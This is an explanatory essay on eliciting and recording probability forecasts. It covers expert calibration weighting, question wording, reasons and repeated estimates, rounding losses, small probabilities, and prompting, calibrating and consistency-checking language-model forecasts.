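The second expert set her low and high figures too close together, so the true value fell outside her range six times. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. But even if the second expert's informativeness score were three times the first's, the first would get more than 100 times as much weight.

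This method works the same way whether experts store their judgements or construct them, because it measures only how good their answers are. It assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real one, which is more plausible if the test questions are about rebellions in the same parliament than if they are about rainfall.

### How to word and divide the question

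One version of a question is a poor guide to what an expert thinks, because the probability given can change with the description of the event and the number of categories. The interviewer could ask half the experts for the chance that the government will fall and the other half for the chance that it will survive. If the averages are 45% and 70%, they add up to 115%, and the experts should discuss why before anyone uses either number.

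With only one expert, the interviewer can ask for the probability that an event will happen and, some time later, the probability that it won't. Asking for them together would hide any inconsistency, because an expert who has just said 45% can subtract it from 100. If the expert has a settled belief and the inconsistency comes from converting it into numbers, comparing the two answers helps to correct the conversion. If she is constructing her probabilities, the second question may remind her of things she overlooked. The interviewer can benefit from asking both questions without knowing which is the case.

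Experts also need to agree on what they are predicting. "The government will be in trouble" could mean a lost vote to one expert and bad polls to another. Asking whether the government will lose a confidence vote by 24 December leaves less room for different interpretations, and the forecast can be checked afterwards.

### Should experts give reasons?

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran the best-known test of asking for reasons in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). They thought people become overconfident partly because they look for evidence that justifies the answer they have chosen. In their main experiment, volunteers answered ten two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability that each answer was right. They then answered ten more, but first had to list every reason they could find for and against each option. They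 spent about three minutes on each question.

In the second experiment, 200 other volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The table shows their overconfidence (average confidence minus the share of right answers) with and without the exercise. The calibration score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and the share of right answers, so lower is better.

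| Exercise | Overconfidence without | Overconfidence with | Calibration score without | Calibration score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 9.1 points | 2.8 points | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 | 9.4 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One contrary reason | 7.4 | 5.2 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Supporting reasons made almost no difference, which suggests that people were already thinking of them. Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contrary reasons help. However, the results don't show that it is better to leave out the supporting reason. The calibration score fell by 0.006 both when people gave only a contrary reason and when they gave one contrary and one supporting reason, although only the first fall was statistically reliable. The fall in overconfidence after a single contrary reason could also have been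 due to chance.

The full list had a larger effect, but everyone answered the ordinary questions first and may have improved with practice. Practice can't be the main explanation in the second experiment, because the group that gave supporting reasons practised just as much and hardly changed.

Even people who listed reasons for both answers seemed to base their confidence on the reasons for the answer they chose. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the rated strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but at 0.00 with the rated strength of the first reason for the rejected answer. Listing contrary reasons may therefore have made people more cautious in general, without making them weigh those reasons properly on each question.

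This looks like the rationalisation described in the opening section, but a stored signal could also be too high because the person searched her memory one-sidedly before answering. Considering contrary reasons could correct either error, though it could also lower confidence that was already accurate. The experiments provide little evidence about this risk because the participants were overconfident to begin with.

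If our analyst thinks the government will fall, the interviewer might ask her how it could survive. This is a reasonable extension of the quiz results, though Koriat and colleagues didn't test forecasts. The interviewer also has to make sure she actually gives contrary reasons, since 11 of the 66 people asked for one were left out of the main analysis because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Koriat and colleagues also cite earlier work in which telling people to try harder did not reduce hindsight bias, but having them explain how an event that hadn't happened could have occurred greatly reduced it.

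### Should experts estimate twice?

Averaging two guesses by the same person can improve accuracy, but the gain is small if the second guess is much like the first. In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed a way to make the two guesses differ more. The person assumes that her first estimate was wrong, considers which of her assumptions could have caused the error, and makes a new estimate from changed assumptions. In their test on the dates of historical events, averaging improved accuracy more with this method than when people simply guessed again.

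The steps matter most for someone who would otherwise repeat a stored number, because they make her construct a new one. They may also help someone who constructed her first number, by directing her to evidence she didn't use. But they can't show whether the first number was stored, because they require a new number either way.

An interviewer should be careful about how far the assumptions change. Suppose our analyst gives a 30% chance that the government will fall, taking for granted that its smaller partner will stay in the coalition. If the partner leaves, she thinks the chance is 80%. The plain average is 55%. But if she gives the partner only a 20% chance of leaving, her probabilities imply

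0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%.

The average is too high because it treats the partner as equally likely to leave or stay. For probabilities, it is therefore safer to ask for a new overall estimate that allows for the chance that the doubtful assumption is false than for one that takes it to be false. This advice follows from the arithmetic, and Herzog and Hertwig's experiment didn't test it.

### How finely should we record the number?

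Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which he took as favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story to introduce a test of how much information people lose when they replace numbers with broad categories.

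They analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, from tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and calculated how much worse its *Brier score* became. This score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For example, a 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The table gives the average percentage increase in the score after rounding.

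| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases from the 2015 US intelligence scale | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three levels of confidence | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two ("likely" or "unlikely") | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% each year. Their losses look enormous partly because their scores were so good. If a forecaster says 95% and the event happens, her score is 0.0025. Rounding 95% to 83.3%, the middle of the top third of the scale, raises it to 0.028, which is 11 times as high but only 0.025 worse. A few questions also raise the averages. The superforecasters' median loss was 55% with three levels and 1.7% with the seven official phrases.

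For most forecasters, then, rounding to three levels loses useful information, while rounding to seven well-chosen categories loses very little. Recording the original number takes no extra effort and loses no information, so there is seldom a good reason to round it. But these results don't show that a forecast of 71% means anything different from one of 70%. About half the forecasts were multiples of 10, and another quarter were other multiples of 5. *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* (Clements, 2021) finds that American economists also round their probabilities of a decline.

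Friedman and colleagues simulated verbal answers by rounding numerical ones, rather than randomly assigning people to answer in words or numbers. Real readers may interpret a phrase less consistently than this. In an experiment with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) found that people's interpretations agreed better with an official scale when they saw a number, with or without the phrase, than when they saw only the phrase.

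It is tempting to conclude that people must have precise probabilities in their heads, or the detail in their forecasts would be noise. But a freshly constructed number can be just as informative. Suppose that when our analyst says 70%, such events happen 70% of the time. Her expected Brier score for these forecasts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If we record them as 83.3%, it becomes

0.21 + (0.833 − 0.70)² = 0.228,

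which is about 8% worse. The calculation contains nothing about where the 70% came from. She could have remembered it, or worked it out a minute ago from the fact that 7 of the last 10 similar governments fell. She might even have said 60% on another day. As long as her numbers are well calibrated, rounding them makes her forecasts worse on average.

### Very small probabilities

Fine scales matter most for very unlikely events. An insurer with a possible loss of £1 billion expects to lose £10 million if the chance is 1%, but only £100,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. Both forecasts would fall into the lowest category on every scale above. The Brier score hardly distinguishes them either, because a 1% forecast scores an almost perfect 0.0001 when the event doesn't happen.

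People also give unstable answers when asked about very small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about a tournament on existential risk run by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how people usually treat these probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked. It calls this the "Heisenberg effect", after the idea that measuring something can disturb it. If so, many of these probabilities are reconstructions, and asking for them makes them larger.

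According to the post, the institute wanted to identify and test better methods for eliciting low probabilities. In an experiment on health surveys, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% on a visual scale from 0% to 100% than in response to an open question, with or without a magnifier that appeared when they clicked on the scale. The visual scales seemed slightly more valid where the formats differed. This is encouraging, but ordinary health risks are much larger than 1 in 10,000.

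Until there is better evidence for one format, an interviewer could ask for a small probability both as a percentage and as odds, such as "1 in 5,000". If an expert answers 0.5% and 1 in 5,000, her answers differ by a factor of 25. She could then compare the event with others whose frequency she knows before settling on a figure.

### Asking a language model for a forecast

A user can easily ask a model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier replies. As with a person's repeated guesses, averaging the answers removes some of the randomness but not an error that every run shares. Disagreement between runs can also be useful. Sarfati and colleagues used the spread of a model's answers before reasoning to decide which questions were worth reasoning about, which cut the tokens it wrote by 30% to 47% with no loss of accuracy. Their model had to name an outcome. When a model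 instead gives the probability of a fixed event, agreement between runs shows that its forecast is stable, not that the outcome is nearly certain, since the model could answer 50% every time.

Changing the prompt has been less successful. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The table gives the average change for some of the additions.

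| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Avoid bias towards round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select a forecast | +0.033 |

Only the last two prompts differed reliably from the plain request, and both made forecasts worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning also made forecasts more extreme, on average 20 percentage points away from 50% rather than 13. In a follow-up study that included two early reasoning models, no prompt reliably improved accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues see a slight benefit from asking models to consider how often similar events happen, but in the first study it was too small to rule out chance. Newer models may respond differently.

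These prompts rarely improved the models' forecasts, but they did change the numbers, so their failure doesn't show that the forecasts were stored. Listing pros and cons, the closest equivalent to Koriat and colleagues' exercise, had no clear effect, so an approach that helps people build a judgement may not help a model.

The information a model sees before it forecasts can also affect its answer. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, built a continuing test called Prophet Arena, with 1,367 resolved events by October 2025. They gave every model the same news and the latest prices from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The models' forecasts were well calibrated. But a model could have been about as well calibrated as the market just by copying its prices, for example by forecasting 80% when a bet paying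 a dollar was priced at 80 cents. Anyone who wants the model's own opinion should ask for it before showing the price, just as they would ask an expert before telling her what her colleagues think.

### Correcting a model's numbers afterwards

A developer with a record of resolved questions can correct a model's forecasts without changing how it makes them. One common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the log odds:

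ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the model's forecast, *q* the corrected one, and past results determine *a* and *b*. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, a forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. This can greatly improve the calibration of an overconfident model. It can't improve discrimination, because the forecasts stay in the same order as long as *b* is positive.

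Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small language model to correct another model's forecasts more flexibly. Given a question and the other model's forecast, it produces a single probability and a range of plausible ones. They trained it on 7,824 questions that had resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Its forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from the usual corrections, and it did better than models specially trained to forecast.

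The range is hard to learn from outcomes alone, because two curves that both average 60% predict a single yes or no equally well, even if one has a standard deviation of 7 points and the other 20. So Dai and colleagues also trained the corrector on human forecasts, using data on how much forecasters disagreed on one platform and how much the market price had moved on the other. The width of the range predicted forecasting errors better than the model's stated confidence did.

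Because the corrector reads the question, it can use information beyond the first model's number. It may have learned that certain kinds of event are rare, or what human forecasters tend to think about them. Its success therefore doesn't show that the first model had a better probability that it failed to report. The advice to correct forecasts against past results applies whether the numbers are stored or constructed, and would also apply to a human expert with a long enough record.

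### Checking that the numbers fit together

Users can also check whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent before anyone knows the outcome. Yang and colleagues describe work by Paleka and others on this kind of check, and give the example of a 60% chance for each of the two main parties to win the 2024 US presidential election. Someone who believed both figures would pay up to 60 cents for a $1 bet on each party. Only one bet could pay out, so she would spend $1.20 and get back at most $1.

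Other checks follow the same principle. A government can't be more likely to fall by March than by the following Christmas, and the chance that it falls and the opposition wins can't be higher than the chance that it falls. A model that fails such a check must have at least one number wrong, but numbers that pass can still all be wrong. For example, a model that gave every party an equal chance of winning would be consistent.

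When testing a model, it is best to ask related questions in separate conversations so that it can't adjust one number to fit another. If the numbers conflict, the user can rescale them. For example, if two parties are each given a 60% chance of winning and nobody else can win, each becomes 50%. But rescaling assumes that both numbers were wrong to the same degree. If there is time, it is better to go back to the evidence to find out which number should change.
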